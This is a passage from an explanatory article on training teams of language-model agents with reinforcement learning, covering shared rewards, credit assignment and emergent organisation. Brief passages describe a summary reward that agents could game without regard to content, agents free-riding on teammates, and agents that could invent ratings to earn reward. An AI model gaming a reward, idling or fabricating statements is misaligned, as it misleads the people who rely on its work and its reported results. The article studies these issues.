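where A⁽ᵍ⁾ is the advantage of joint response g, aᵢ⁽ᵍ⁾ is agent i's part of it, hᵢ⁽ᵍ⁾ is what that agent had read, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights. Because the joint policy is a product of separate policies, its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent, so each agent can compute its update without reading the others' responses. Averaged over enough rollouts, these updates move the weights towards a higher team return.

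This is a form of *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Training uses the score of the whole team's work, which no single agent could compute from its own response. Once training ends, each agent acts on its own prompt and history. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that this lets agents work in parallel and keeps each one's context shorter. Older methods often use a *centralised critic*, a network that sees information from all the agents and predicts how well the team will do. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a critic for language models that reads the full transcript and tool logs, and can learn that some reviews add text without improving the work. Liu and colleagues argue that such critics don't scale well to the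 huge number of possible responses, so they use the group mean instead.

The drawback is that an agent gets the same advantage whether or not it did anything useful. Suppose a helper and a main agent write four programs together, each program's return is the number of tests it passes out of ten, and the mean return is 5.

| Joint response | Helper function | Main function | Return | Advantage for both |
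|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does nothing | Solves the problem alone | 9 | +4 |
| 2 | Correct | Misses some cases | 6 | +1 |
| 3 | Correct | Misuses the helper's result | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | Correct | Usually crashes | 1 | −4 |

This update makes the idle helper function more likely and, on balance, the correct ones less likely. More rollouts would average out this chance effect, but they wouldn't help once the main agent has learned to solve everything alone. The helper's choice then hardly affects the return, so its advantages average out to about zero and training doesn't push it toward useful work.

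Liu and colleagues partly avoid this with their bonus for programs whose main function makes real use of the helper. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), few methods for language models train every agent on an unchanged shared reward. Other methods train only the planner or estimate each agent's contribution.

### Two small models learn to write together

Liu and colleagues first tried MAGRPO on two writing tasks. In the first, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, summarised the same Reddit post, one writing a short summary and the other a longer one. In the second, the agents expanded a scientific abstract into an introduction, one writing the background and the other the methods. They compared the trained pairs with one Qwen3-4B model and with untrained pairs. Returns are percentages of the maximum.

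| Method | Summaries: return | Summaries: seconds | Introductions: return | Introductions: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 36.7 | 6.6 | 44.9 | 6.5 |
| Pair working in parallel, untrained | 23.2 | 2.1 | 59.6 | 2.1 |
| Pair working in sequence, untrained | 21.7 | 4.3 | 87.7 | 4.3 |
| Pair with one round of discussion, untrained | 22.3 | 4.3 | 76.6 | 4.3 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO | 94.5 | 2.1 | 93.1 | 2.1 |

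The trained pair and the untrained pair working in parallel were both about three times as fast as the single model, so the speed came from running two smaller models at once. Training raised the return without slowing the pair down.

A bigger problem is what the return measures. For the summaries, a pair gets full marks for length if one text is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the other. It also gets points for enough different words in the longer text, some shared vocabulary, and transition words from several categories, such as contrast and explanation. The transition score is 0.6 × log(n + 1), capped at 1, where n is the number of categories, so five categories are enough for full marks if the logarithm is natural.

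No part of this reward compares the summaries with the post. A pair of agents could write the same two well-proportioned texts for every post and earn the maximum reward. There is no report that the trained agents did this, but the return doesn't measure how good their summaries were. It does show that two agents can learn to match each other's length and style without seeing each other's text.

Even the untrained pairs did fairly well on introductions, partly because that task rewards texts of similar length, which two copies of one model tend to write anyway. The trained pair scored slightly lower than the single model on transition words, 69.7 against 71.1, and gained mostly on structure, which covers length and variety of words. The writing experiments didn't include a trained single model, so they can't show whether training a pair works better than training one model on the same reward.

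### What the programmers learned

The coding experiments are a better test because they run the programs and include a trained single model. One Qwen2.5-Coder-3B agent wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, while the single model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The experiments used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, and CoopHumanEval, which Liu and colleagues built from problems that divide sensibly into two functions. The table gives the share of tests passed.

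| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model, untrained | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| Single 7B model, trained | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two 3B agents, untrained, no communication | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two 3B agents, untrained, main agent reads the helper's code | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Two 3B agents, trained, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two 3B agents, trained, two turns with feedback | 68.4% | 75.0% |

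Training raised the scores of the two 3B agents, which did not communicate, from 42.5% to 61.6% on HumanEval and from 40.1% to 71.2% on CoopHumanEval. Training the single model on similar problems raised its scores by only one to three points, so better general programming probably doesn't explain the pair's much larger improvement. The main agent seems to have become better at guessing what the helper would write, and the helper at writing what the main agent expected.

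It is less clear whether the pair beats a single model. With one turn, the pair did worse than the trained single model on HumanEval and better on CoopHumanEval. With two turns, the pair did better on both, but it received feedback on its first attempt from outside tools or models, and the single model did not. The test sets also look small. Many of the reported success rates on CoopHumanEval are exact multiples of 1/16, which suggests about 16 test problems. If so, the one-turn pair's 4.5-point lead there amounts to less than one problem, although the scores are averages over ten runs.

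Liu and colleagues identified four ways in which the agents divided the work:

- **Fallback:** The main function calls the helper but includes its own solution in case the helper fails. In a program that compares two values of different types, the helper crashed on text and the main function's backup took over.
- **Decoration:** The helper does most of the work, and the main function handles special cases or the format of the result.
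- **Coordination:** The main function splits the problem and calls the helper on each part. To swap upper and lower case in a text, it passed the helper one letter at a time.
- **Filtering:** The helper checks a condition, and the main function uses the result to choose what to do, as in the prime-number program.

The prompts assigned the two roles but didn't mention any of these patterns. The patterns appeared during training, though the bonus for using the helper encouraged some form of cooperation. Coordination and filtering were less common than fallback and decoration, and produced more errors. Fallback protects the main agent against a weak helper, but some of the work is done twice.

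### Does training together beat training alone?

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared training a team on a shared reward with training a single model alone and then putting copies of it in every role of the same team. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and code, and tested three kinds of team. In the first, a generator answers and an evaluator can send the answer back for revision. In the second, three models answer independently and an aggregator picks or combines their answers. The third has an orchestrator, three workers and a model that writes the final answer. When the team was trained on a shared reward, every role received the same reward for the team's final answer.

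All 36 trained teams did better than their untrained versions. The table shows mathematics accuracy for the 1.7-billion-parameter model when each role had its own trained weights.

| Set-up | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, one response | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7% | 57.6% |
| Three answers and an aggregator | 31.2% | 50.9% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 32.1% | 55.5% |

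All three trained teams scored higher here than the single model did with one response. But copies of the separately trained model, placed in the same roles, matched or beat the second and third kinds of team. Only the generator and evaluator did better by training together, and only when they had separate weights, though this advantage disappeared on code with the largest model.

Answers in mathematics were limited to 5,120 tokens, and many ran out of space. The evaluator learned to send unfinished answers back, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting a single trained model write a longer response closed most of its gap with the team. The agents' cooperation mainly served to get around a token limit that a developer could raise.

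Zeng and colleagues also found that the shared reward reinforced a model's wrong answer whenever the team got the question right. This explains only part of why the team's problem-solvers were less accurate than a model trained alone, because the three voters were still less accurate when each was rewarded for its own answer.

When all the roles shared one set of weights, the deciding role had a disproportionate influence on them, and the problem-solving roles learned slowly. This happened because the method averaged over the tokens in each output, so a token in a short verdict counted for much more than one in a long solution. Separate weights avoided this and usually led to higher peak accuracy, but accuracy could then decline if training continued. Zeng and colleagues trained each set-up only once and treat differences below about two points as ties.

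A team that works well together may also depend on the particular partners it trained with. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study agents that share a reward but each pay for their own effort:

uᵢ = R(a₁, …, aₙ) − cᵢ(aᵢ)

If one agent's work is enough to earn the full reward, a pair in which one agent works and the other does nothing is stable. Such a pair does well in training, but the idle agent will fail if its next partner is also idle. Under a purely shared reward, working doesn't lower an agent's own reward, but it would if training penalized each agent for its own token use.

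In their experiments, mostly on standard multi-agent benchmarks, a common training method repeatedly produced this kind of free-riding. To prevent it, they trained each agent against a somewhat worse version of its partner. An idle agent then loses a lot if the partner stops working, so it learns to contribute. This reduced free-riding and improved results with unfamiliar partners, although the test on language models was small and preliminary.

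## How can training tell which agent helped?

Suppose a tester agent writes a correct test that exposes a bug in a coder agent's program, but the coder fails to fix it. A shared reward gives both agents the same low score, so training on this run makes both the good test and the failed repair less likely. A method that scored the agents separately could avoid this noise and learn from fewer runs.

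### Comparing like with like

GRPO compares a response with other responses to the same prompt, but in a team conversation the prompts soon differ. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a coder and a tester that revise their work over up to four turns. If four runs start from one problem, the coder's four first programs answer the same prompt, so GRPO can compare them. By the second turn, each coder's prompt contains a different program and a different test. Each response is then the only one in its group, so its reward equals the group's average and its advantage is zero. Averaging across the four runs anyway gives a noisy baseline, because it compares a coder that was given an almost correct program with one that was given a hopeless one.

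Their method, AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), branches at every turn. Each agent writes a group of four candidate responses to its current prompt. The candidate with the highest reward goes into the conversation, and the process repeats for the next agent. With two agents and four turns, this takes 32 responses per problem. Four complete runs would also take 32, but with AT-GRPO every response has three others to the same prompt for comparison.

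The reward for agent i adds a team score and a score for the agent's own job:

rᵢ = α × r_team + r_localᵢ

The experiments set α to 1. In coding, the team reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward depends mostly on the same tests, while the tester's depends mostly on whether a known correct program passes the test the tester wrote.

Suppose the program passes only 20% of the hidden tests, and two of the tester's four candidate tests are correct. If each candidate gets the team reward of 0.2, plus a local reward of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, the totals are 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.7, so the correct tests get an advantage of +0.5 even though the team is failing. The team reward doesn't affect the advantages because it is the same for all four candidates.

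Because training always continues from the best candidate, later turns start from better work than the agents would usually produce, and the agents get less practice at recovering from a bad start. After training, each agent writes only one response, and its teammate has to work with it even if it is poor. Choosing the best candidate also assumes that the response with the best immediate score leads to the best final result. Zhao and colleagues prove that their greedy choice is optimal if this assumption holds, but the assumption can fail. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, pushing the nearest box onto its target may block the way for the next one.

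They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the 8B model's success rates in per cent. The last column gives the rates when each role has its own weights.

| Task | Single agent, GRPO | Team, untrained | Team, GRPO | Team, AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Sudoku | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Finding a path through a grid | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
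| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the planning results as a rise from 14.0–47.0% to 96.0–99.5%, a range that covers the larger model and omits the single agent's 54% on Sudoku. The 1.7B team did nearly as well on Sudoku and path-finding but solved only 11.5% of the Sokoban puzzles. Average gains over a trained single agent were smaller in coding (3.9 to 7.6 points) and mathematics (about 9 to 18 points).

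The single agent is also a weak baseline, because in planning and mathematics the teams had a member that could write and run code. The comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same team is more useful. For the 8B model, the new grouping made no difference on Sudoku or path-finding but a large difference on Sokoban. In coding and mathematics, ordinary GRPO often made the team perform worse than it had before training, and AT-GRPO avoided this.

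In the Sokoban records from before training, one agent computed a route for the box, but its partner walked that route itself and hit a wall. After training, the partner walked around behind the box, then pushed it.

Training the agents together was essential in path-finding. Two 1.7B agents trained separately and then combined solved 16% of the problems, while two trained together solved 96%. Swapping the weights of the jointly trained pair cut their success rate to 6%. Zeng and colleagues had found that separately trained copies usually match a co-trained team, but their agents mostly solved the same kind of problem in different roles. In path-finding, one agent writes the code and the other checks its output.

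Local rewards take effort to design and require a way to check each role's work. They can also reveal too much about the solution. In path-finding, 80% of the planner's local reward depended on whether its move lay on a shortest path. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the planning experiments with rewards only for final success and valid formatting. Scores fell from 93% to 89% in path-finding and from 96% to 93% in Sokoban, so the extra information in the local rewards explains little of the gain. In coding, collecting the responses for one training update took about eight minutes, compared with four for a single agent that answers once.

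### Training only the orchestrator

If only one agent learns, there is no credit to divide. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used this approach to train an orchestrator that can create its own workers. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The workers, or *subagents*, are copies of earlier versions of the model, and their weights stay frozen during training. The orchestrator treats their reports as information from its environment, like search results. The Kimi Team froze the subagents both to avoid the credit problem and because training everything at once can be unstable.

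The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it may settle into doing everything itself. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by launching many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last part scores the final result. Training gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two parts, to zero, leaving only the score for the result.

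A limit on *critical steps* also encourages a sensible division of work. The critical steps in each stage of a run are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage has 11 critical steps, although the agents took 21 in total. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 5 steps reduces the number of critical steps to 7, while adding more short jobs leaves it unchanged.

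On broad web searches, the orchestrated team scored 79.0% on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. Kimi's announcement describes teams of up to 100 subagents making as many as 1,500 tool calls. These results compare the whole system with one agent, so they don't test whether freezing the subagents was better than training them. Frozen subagents never learn to write better reports, so the orchestrator can only work around their weaknesses.

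Yang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *MAESTRO*, also train only a central agent, which chooses among solutions from other agents and explains its choice. They divide the credit within its response, training the tokens that state the choice on whether it was right and the explanation on a ranking of the candidate solutions. With an 8B Llama model, this method scored 62.9% on a set of mathematics problems, against 61.3% for ordinary GRPO applied to the whole response.

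### Rewarding the information in a message

A final score shows little about how much a single message in a long discussion helped. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple task in which the value of each message can be calculated. Two to four agents have to choose the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or +1, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, so the agents need to share the ones they have and ask for the ones they lack.

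Their method, CoSIR, calculates how probable the right option is given what each agent has seen and heard. It does this by counting the complete tables that fit the agent's information, leaving out tables with a tie for first place. The *team surprisal* is

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(right option | what agent i knows)

An agent that gives the right option a probability of 1/4 adds two bits to the total, one that gives it 1/2 adds one bit, and one that is certain of it adds none. A message's value is the amount by which it lowers this total.

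A smaller version has two agents, two options and two ratings per option. Option A is rated 0 for cost and +1 for safety, and option B is rated 0 for both, so A is better. Agent 1 knows both of A's ratings and neither of B's. Agent 2 knows every rating except A's safety rating.

Before anyone speaks, agent 1 knows that B's ratings could be any of nine combinations. Two would cause a tie, and A wins in six of the other seven. Agent 2 knows that A's total is −1, 0 or +1. A total of 0 would cause a tie. Leaving out that tie, A has an even chance of winning.

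| Latest message | Agent 1: P(A is best) | Agent 2: P(A is best) | Team surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6/7 | 1/2 | 1.22 bits |
| Agent 1: "A's safety is +1" | 6/7 | 1 | 0.22 bits |
| Agent 2: "B's cost is 0" | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

Agent 1's message is worth 1 bit and agent 2's is worth 0.22. If agent 2 then adds that B's safety is 0, that message is true but worth nothing, because agent 1 can already rule out a win for B. In training, Chen and colleagues multiply these values by 0.7, because listeners sometimes miss a message, and subtract a small penalty for each statement.

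An agent could also lower the surprisal by inventing a rating that happens to favour the right option. CoSIR therefore gives no positive reward for statements the speaker has no evidence for, and it penalises made-up ones. A true rating can make the right option look worse for a while, for example if it reports that option's one weakness, so CoSIR doesn't punish supported statements for raising the surprisal. It rewards a question according to how much a truthful answer would help. The probabilities describe what a perfect reasoner would conclude from a message, but a language model may ignore the message, so CoSIR also scores the agents' private answers for choosing sensibly and adding up the ratings correctly.

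At each turn, the model writes 16 candidate messages, and the discussion continues from one picked at random. Unlike AT-GRPO, this method exposes the agents to the consequences of mediocre messages.

Chen and colleagues then tested the models on seven tasks they had not trained on, including group decisions based on private facts, mathematics discussions and logic puzzles. The outcome-only version used the same training game but rewarded only the team's final result. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks.

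| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Each model improved on all seven tasks, though some gains were tiny. Qwen3-8B gained the most on HiddenBench, where agents must pool private facts to reach a decision. Its score there rose from 64.2% to 75.0%. The agents also disclosed more of their private facts and ignored teammates less often. But they repeated finished steps in about 85% of conversations both before and after training.

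The transfer is important because the reward can't be calculated outside the training game. It requires a complete list of the facts and of who knows each one, which nobody has for an open-ended task.

### Removing one agent, or describing its part in words

Another way to measure an agent's contribution is to estimate what the team would have achieved without it. This is *counterfactual credit*:

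Cᵢ = R(whole team) − R(team without agent i)

Training can estimate an agent's contribution by comparing the team's result with and without its help. If a program passes 80% of its tests with the tester's help and 50% without it, the tester's credit is 0.3. Researchers first developed such methods for small networks. One such method, COMA (2018), keeps the other agents' actions fixed and compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of the actions it could have chosen.

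Removing an agent to measure its contribution can mislead if another agent can replace it. Suppose two agents report the same decisive fact, worth 1 bit. Removing either report alone changes nothing, so both agents get zero credit. *Shapley values*, from game theory, solve this by adding the contributions one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. Whichever report comes first adds 1 bit and the other adds nothing, so each agent gets half a bit.

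CoSIR uses both ideas when a message contains several statements. It first removes each statement in turn. If it can't scale the results to match the value of the whole message, it averages over possible orders for up to six statements. Six statements have 720 possible orders, but each check is only a quick probability calculation. In an ordinary conversation, removing a message changes what everyone says afterwards, so a reliable estimate requires running the rest of the discussion again, preferably several times. This extra computation may help to explain why such methods are rare. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works up to May 2026, found only one that explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages.

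Yao and colleagues' method, LangMARL, assigns credit in words. Each agent's policy is a written set of instructions. After a run, a language model acting as a central critic reads the whole record and explains how each agent helped or harmed the result. Further model calls turn these explanations into suggested changes, combine the suggestions from several runs and rewrite each agent's instructions. The weights stay the same, so everything the agents learn is in their prompts.

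Yao and colleagues compared LangMARL with methods that also learn from written feedback but don't divide credit between agents. After five rounds, LangMARL scored 60.2% on questions that require combining several facts, and the best alternative scored 59.1%. In programming, LangMARL scored 73.2% and the best alternative 70.1%. The advantage was clearer in Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball and each piston sees only its own surroundings. With 20 pistons, LangMARL earned an average reward of 22.9, against 14.3 for the best alternative.

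Written credit can describe what an agent should do differently, which a single number can't. But LangMARL doesn't test the critic's explanation of the result by removing or changing the agent's actions, so a plausible but wrong explanation would go straight into an agent's instructions.

### Is individual credit necessary?

One reason to leave the reward undivided is that its updates already point in the right direction on average. Dividing the credit adds a judgement that may be wrong, and a local reward may reinforce work that the team doesn't need. Teams can also learn without dividing the credit, as Avalon-M1 did with one undivided advantage.

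The argument for giving agents individual credit is that the team's reward is a noisy measure of what each one contributed. If ten agents contribute independently and their contributions vary equally, then for any one agent, nine-tenths of the variation in the team's reward comes from the other nine. Zhang calls this problem "credit diffusion", and it should get worse as teams grow.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the main options on the same team of research agents. Its method, LEAD-RL, trains the orchestrator and subagents together. A separate model, which is given the correct answer, reads each subagent's report and labels it helpful, harmful or neutral. Helpful reports never receive a negative advantage, and harmful reports never receive a positive one. Neutral reports and the orchestrator keep the team's advantage.

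The three kinds of training started from the same model and used the same data. The results are for BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts on the web.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Everyone, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
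| Everyone, LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Shared credit made helpful reports rarer, as one would expect if subagents were losing credit for good work in failed runs. The result for training only the orchestrator is a reason for caution about Kimi's approach. Wu and colleagues suggest that an orchestrator trained with frozen workers may work poorly with updated copies of itself when one model later fills both roles. But their model was much smaller than Kimi K2.5, and the differences in accuracy are modest, with LEAD-RL gaining only one point over the starting model. The report labels are weaker evidence than the accuracy, because they measure the same quality that LEAD-RL's judge encouraged during training.

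Together with CoSIR's lead of about three points over outcome-only training, this favours individual credit where there is a reliable way to check each contribution, but it doesn't show that shared credit fails. Wu and colleagues used only four runs per question, which makes a shared reward very noisy, and LEAD-RL also needed a large model to judge the reports. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues report whether shared credit would catch up if the same extra computation were used for more runs.

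## What organisation appears when a large team is trained together?

In most teams trained so far, researchers chose the roles, such as a coder and a tester. Kimi's orchestrator could create its own workers, but only the orchestrator learned. If every member learns and the team decides who does what, training might produce a form of organisation that nobody designed.

General Reasoning tried training a large team together in November 2026 with Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. The company builds training environments for language-model agents, according to AI Engineer's *General Reasoning*. Its technical report, *Avalon-M1*, covers training in 147 environments, including software projects, scientific problems, betting markets and games.

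### A company staffed by one model

Each task starts with a single agent, an orchestrator that General Reasoning calls the CEO. It reads the task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists. Each specialist gets a title such as "Data Engineer", a job description and a set of tools. The CEO can also do some of the work itself and hire or fire agents later.

The agents share a folder of files and a message board with topic channels. Each agent chooses how closely to follow each channel, which matters because every message takes up space in its context. At the full setting, every new post appears in the agent's next prompt. The light setting shows only a snippet of each post, and a muted channel delivers nothing unless a post mentions the agent by name. Agents can also send private messages, keep longer documents in an archive, and read the complete record of a teammate's work, including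 its reasoning. Messages never interrupt an agent in the middle of a step.

The CEO and the specialists all run on the same weights. A tester differs from a builder only in its context, which consists of its job description and whatever it has read and done since. The weights therefore have to contain the skills for every role and for deciding which roles a task needs.

### One advantage for every token

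For each task, General Reasoning recorded 16 runs with the same limit on hires. As in GRPO, each run's advantage came from comparing its reward, added up over all the agents, with the rest of the group. Every token that any agent wrote in the run then got that advantage, whether it belonged to the CEO's plan, the tester's bug report or an idle joke in the chat channel. General Reasoning didn't train the agents on text they had only received. (Some betting and trading environments used a different formula for the advantage, to discourage teams from risking everything.)

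This method doesn't try to work out which models helped. General Reasoning relied on a large number of runs to average out the noise. Each update used 3,200 runs (200 groups of 16) at the start of training and up to 14,400 (900 groups) later, whereas Wu and colleagues had only four runs per question when shared credit did badly in their comparison. So shared credit can train a team of nine language models, but General Reasoning didn't train a version with individual credit, so we don't know whether that would have worked better. The company doubts that shared credit alone would work for teams of hundreds, where the noise would be much worse.

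### Why the team has a deadline

A reward based only on the final result gives agents no reason to work in parallel. Suppose a program has to pass 300 tests. A single agent can get the program to pass 60 more tests each hour, while a team spends half an hour planning and then adds 120 an hour. Without a time limit, both eventually reach 300 and earn the same reward.

| Time limit | Tests passed by one agent | Tests passed by the team |
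|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 120 | 180 |
| 5 hours | 300 | 300 |

With a two-hour limit, the team earns more. With half an hour, it spends all its time planning. With five hours, the two earn the same, although the team finishes two hours earlier. Working faster therefore increases earnings only when the deadline cuts the work short.

Training with a time limit only works if an unfinished task still has a meaningful score. General Reasoning concentrated on such tasks, including software scored by the share of tests it passes and games in which points build up during play. The limit began at two hours and rose steadily to just over five by the end of training. Short runs give feedback sooner, while longer runs let a team make up the time it used for planning. General Reasoning didn't measure whether this schedule helped. In a typical update, 35% to 50% of the runs lasted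 until the deadline.

The reward also encouraged teamwork more directly. In about a fifth of the runs, the CEO had to work alone. In the rest, it could hire up to a set number of specialists, and each position left empty reduced the run's reward.

### Does the organisation beat a single agent?

General Reasoning tested the model on 16 benchmarks not used in training. The average score rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 updates. That average covers four team sizes, including a CEO working alone, so the increase shows that the model improved overall but is weak evidence about the value of teamwork.

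Comparing the same trained model working alone and with hires shows the value of teamwork. The table gives scores in per cent on seven of the benchmarks. The last two columns are for single agents with extra computation.

| Benchmark | Alone | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires | Alone, as many tokens as the 8-hire team | Best of 8 separate attempts, chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
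| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| BrowseComp (obscure facts) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
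| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

With up to eight hires, the model scored higher than its single-agent version on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The average gain over all 16 was 3.6 points, and more than half of that came from the proofs and JobBench. Over the other 14, the average gain was about 1.9 points.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench were lower with eight hires. The drops were two problems out of 51 and six out of 89, with one run per problem, so the hires may not have caused them. But there is no sign that a large team helps with this kind of coding. The largest team wasn't always the best on other tasks either, as proof scores peaked with up to four hires.

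Models don't automatically benefit from being put into this system. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower on average with eight hires than alone in the same system. Another model, Inkling Small, scored 5.2 points lower. Avalon-M1-Mini had learned something these two models hadn't, but it may have been how to use the message board and other tools rather than how to cooperate.

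### The same number of tokens, in less time

The eight-hire team writes four to eight times as many tokens as a single agent on most benchmarks. For a fairer comparison, General Reasoning made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. On the 11 benchmarks where the team had beaten the ordinary single agent, the longer-running agent achieved about four fifths of the team's gain.

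Even that figure slightly overstates the team's advantage, because it leaves out the benchmarks where the team did worse. Across all 14 benchmarks that included this comparison, the team's average lead is only about 0.4 points over the longer-working agent and about 0.8 points over eight separate attempts. The differences were larger on some benchmarks. The team did much better than separate attempts on JobBench, where agents can divide the work, but worse on BrowseComp, where it is often enough for one of eight searches to find the fact.

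Other teams have shown a larger advantage with equal computation. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) describes teams that learn from past collaborations how to divide roles and share information. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, they averaged 66.7%, against 58.7% for their strongest member with the same computation. Choosing the best of the members' separate answers would have scored 59.0%, so the teams must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone. Their advantage may be larger than that of Avalon-M1-Mini's teams partly because Zou's teams combined stronger and weaker members, while Avalon-M1-Mini's were copies of one model. Across eight benchmarks, Zou's teams gained most where they could tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

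The clearest advantage of Avalon-M1-Mini's teams is speed. Actual running times depend on how busy the computers are, so General Reasoning calculated a *derived latency* from the record of each run. Each agent has a clock that advances by one second for every 50 tokens it writes, plus a little for reading, plus the time its tools take. If an agent receives a message from a teammate whose clock is ahead, its clock moves forward to match. The derived latency is the latest time on any agent's clock, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that had to happen in order.

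By this measure, the eight-hire team took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, finishing a proof in 48 minutes instead of 132. Eight separate attempts took about 1.8 times as long as the team, because the slowest had to finish before the model could choose among them. The team does not reduce the computation needed, and these times assume enough hardware for all nine agents to write 50 tokens a second throughout.

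Planning takes time, so the advantage appears only on longer tasks. On DRACO, the team did worse than one agent when General Reasoning limited the research phase to three minutes, but better when the limit was longer. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, the single agent led for roughly the first 24 minutes. Teams with up to two or four hires then overtook it, though they finished only about one point ahead. The team with up to eight hires never gained a clear lead.

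### Lead engineers who mostly build

Early in training, every specialist on a typical team reported directly to the CEO. Later, the CEO more often hired someone to lead the others. In 15 environments where teams built software from scratch, lead engineers made up about 1% of hires during the first 80 updates and 11% by the end.

General Reasoning asked teams of agents to make a football management game. In a successful team from early in training, all eight specialists reported to the CEO. In a successful team from late in training, a lead developer built the first version and others added to it, while an independent tester and the agents in charge of data worked directly with the CEO.

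The lead engineers spent most of their time building. They made twice as many productive tool calls as other specialists, and 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The software engineer Fred Brooks described a similar arrangement as a "surgical team", in which one person does the main work and the others support it. The leads also did some of what economists have long argued managers do, which is to reduce communication by summarising the work of the people below them. The CEO read the lead's record 25 times as often as another specialist's, and used it as a summary of the whole team's progress.

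The CEOs' opening plans changed in the same direction. At the start of training, 71% of the plans for software builds gave different components to different agents. By the end, 36% did. The share of plans in which one agent builds while others test and review rose from 22% to 49%.

The changes were mostly smaller in tasks other than software. In business simulations, the CEO hired more agents to manage risk. In research tasks, it hired fewer researchers and more agents to check their findings.

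### More reviews and offers of help

The share of runs in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In one mathematical task, the CEO suspected a gap in a proof and asked two critics to check it. The proof included the claim that if you colour the numbers 1 to 5 with two colours, two different numbers must have the same colour as their sum. One critic coloured 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue, which disproves the claim. The team submitted another agent's proof instead and got full marks.

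Some reviews were wrong. In a chemistry task, one agent wrongly corrected a colleague who had called a ring of four carbon atoms cyclobutane, and the colleague then corrected the reviewer.

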